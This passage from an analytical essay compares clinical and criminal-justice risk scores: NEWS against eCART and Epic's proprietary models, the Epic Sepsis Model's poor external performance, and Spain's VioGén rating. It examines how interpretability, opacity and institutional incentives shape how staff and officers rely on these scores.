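The 2HELPS2B score helps staff decide how long to record a patient's EEG. Long recordings are costly and uncomfortable, and they can keep the equipment from other patients. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a three-site hospital system that added the score to its EEG reports for this purpose. When the score is low, staff can stop recording sooner and connect another patient. To judge the benefit to patients, a hospital would also have to count the seizures it missed by stopping early. The effect of a bail score is less certain than that of a low 2HELPS2B score, because it depends on whether bail changes what people do.

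### NEWS and its machine-learned rivals

Nurses can calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points score from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, without a computer. It gives up to 3 points for each of seven bedside observations, including pulse, temperature and breathing rate. A patient with a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), a pulse of 115 (2), a temperature of 38.5°C (1) and otherwise normal observations scores 5. The nurse can see at once that breathing and pulse account for most of the total.

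*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with machine-learned systems on the records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. The researchers checked how well each system identified patients who would die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The table shows the AUC for that task and the results over whole hospital stays at a high alert threshold. The threshold for NEWS was 7, and the researchers chose thresholds for the other systems that gave a similar rate of false alarms.

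| System | Type | AUC | Patients with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | boosted trees | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | points score | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | proprietary model | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | proprietary model | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |

A hospital that replaced NEWS with the Epic index would have had a score that was harder to interpret and less accurate. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic had not published the index's structure, so the hospital could not easily have found out why it was less accurate.

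eCART is a much stronger argument for a black box. At a lower threshold, where NEWS was 5, it caught 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations than NEWS did but raised alerts for 41,540 fewer patients. On a busy ward, that many unnecessary alerts could cost more time than nurses save by being able to read the score. Edelson has an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, but the gap was large and appeared at all seven hospital sites.

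The comparison measured how well the scores predict, but not how they affect care, because the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards from the records and nurses had no chance to respond to them. Seeing that a patient's breathing has worsened might lead a nurse to act faster on a NEWS of 7, or to dismiss it. Edelson and colleagues cite an earlier study by Winslow and colleagues, in which hospitals that introduced an older version of eCART moved patients to intensive care earlier and had fewer deaths among high-risk patients. That study did not assign the system at random, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement.

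Stronger trials are rare. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review that found only one trial of a warning score that randomised individual patients. That score made no significant difference to how many patients moved to intensive care.

### A secret regression that predicted poorly

The first Epic Sepsis Model, the logistic regression with secret weights, came out in 2018 and did badly in outside tests. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in a 2021 test at the University of Michigan, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues report AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

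One likely reason, according to Wong and colleagues, is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often give antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on them may give staff no new information. A doctor who read the model's weights might well have noticed this before any hospital started using it, as the pneumonia team noticed the asthma rule. The model had the limited flexibility of a simple formula, but the hospitals that bought it could not inspect that formula.

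The current version, which uses boosted trees, replaced it in 2022 and predicts better. On the same patients at four American health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But Epic also changed how it trained the model. The first version used the same weights everywhere, while *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second as trained on each hospital's own records, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Those two changes might have improved a logistic regression a good deal too.

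Local training also makes scores harder to interpret. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, the one in Oregon 29, MetroHealth in Cleveland 35 and the Emory hospitals in Georgia 37. A patient with a score of 31 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Georgia. A nurse who moved between these hospitals would have to relearn what a score means. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

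### Spanish police and the 95% figure

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour, and women with higher ratings get more protection, including regular patrols (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The questions are simple, but outsiders can't see how the answers are turned into a rating, so the technology auditing group Eticas had to reverse-engineer the calculation for its report *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*.

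Officers may change the rating, but they keep it about 95% of the time. Spanish officials gave that figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), though the German project reframe[Tech] traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm.

That may be true, but the figure doesn't prove it, because officers might have chosen many of the same ratings by themselves. In Dane County, commissioners agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, so the score didn't cause most of their agreement. Suppose two Spanish police stations both keep 95% of VioGén's ratings, but unaided officers would have matched the system in 93% of cases at the first station and only 60% at the second. The system would then have changed about 2 ratings in 100 at the first station and at least 35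 at the second.

Officers also fill in the form themselves, so one who thinks a woman is in danger can answer yes to a doubtful question and raise the rating without overruling the system. Another may keep a rating to avoid being blamed for changing it if the man attacks again. To tell these explanations apart, the police would need to record some officers' own ratings before showing them VioGén's. Researchers have had little access to the data, and one told the BBC in *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

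High agreement doesn't mean the ratings are right either. About 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low one later reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that 55 had a negligible or low rating. Those deaths are a strong reason to look for ratings that officers should have overruled. But judging the system's accuracy from them also requires knowing how many women received each rating and how well the police protected those rated higher. A revised version introduced in January 2025 drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to enter more detail, according to Spain in English (2025).

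### Rules, incentives and authority

Utah's judges rejected most of the PSA's recommendations to release people, while Spanish police changed about 5% of VioGén ratings. Both systems turn a short list of facts into a rating, so simple inputs can't explain the difference. The judges are used to deciding for themselves and have clear authority to do so, whereas the officers follow a national procedure that ties protection to the rating.

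Rules also explain part of what happened in Virginia. Judges there must justify in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines. The tick on the cover sheet extended the guidelines to include alternatives to jail or prison, so a judge who chose an alternative no longer had to write a justification. Some of the effect that Stevenson and Doleac measured at the cutoff may therefore come from judges facing less paperwork and criticism, rather than from what they learned about risk.

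Virginia's separate score for sex offenders shows the role of incentives even more clearly. A high score allowed judges to impose longer sentences than the guidelines otherwise permitted, while a low score had no effect under the rules. Yet sentences fell overall after Virginia introduced the score. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given them an official second opinion to cite if someone they released reoffended. An opaque score could give the same protection, as long as the state endorsed it.

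Policy changes can also hide a score's effect. When Mecklenburg County in North Carolina introduced the PSA in 2014, it released more people before trial without a rise in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed other pretrial policies at the same time, and the PSA replaced an earlier risk assessment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the new score.

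Hospitals that replace NEWS with a machine-learned system such as eCART could compare the two more fairly by switching wards in random order, giving all staff the same amount of training, and keeping the same rules about who must respond to an alert and who may dismiss it. Even then, eCART's better predictions could mask a benefit of staff being able to see how NEWS produces its score, so hospitals would need to record what nurses did after correct and false alerts, as well as how many patients died or moved to intensive care.
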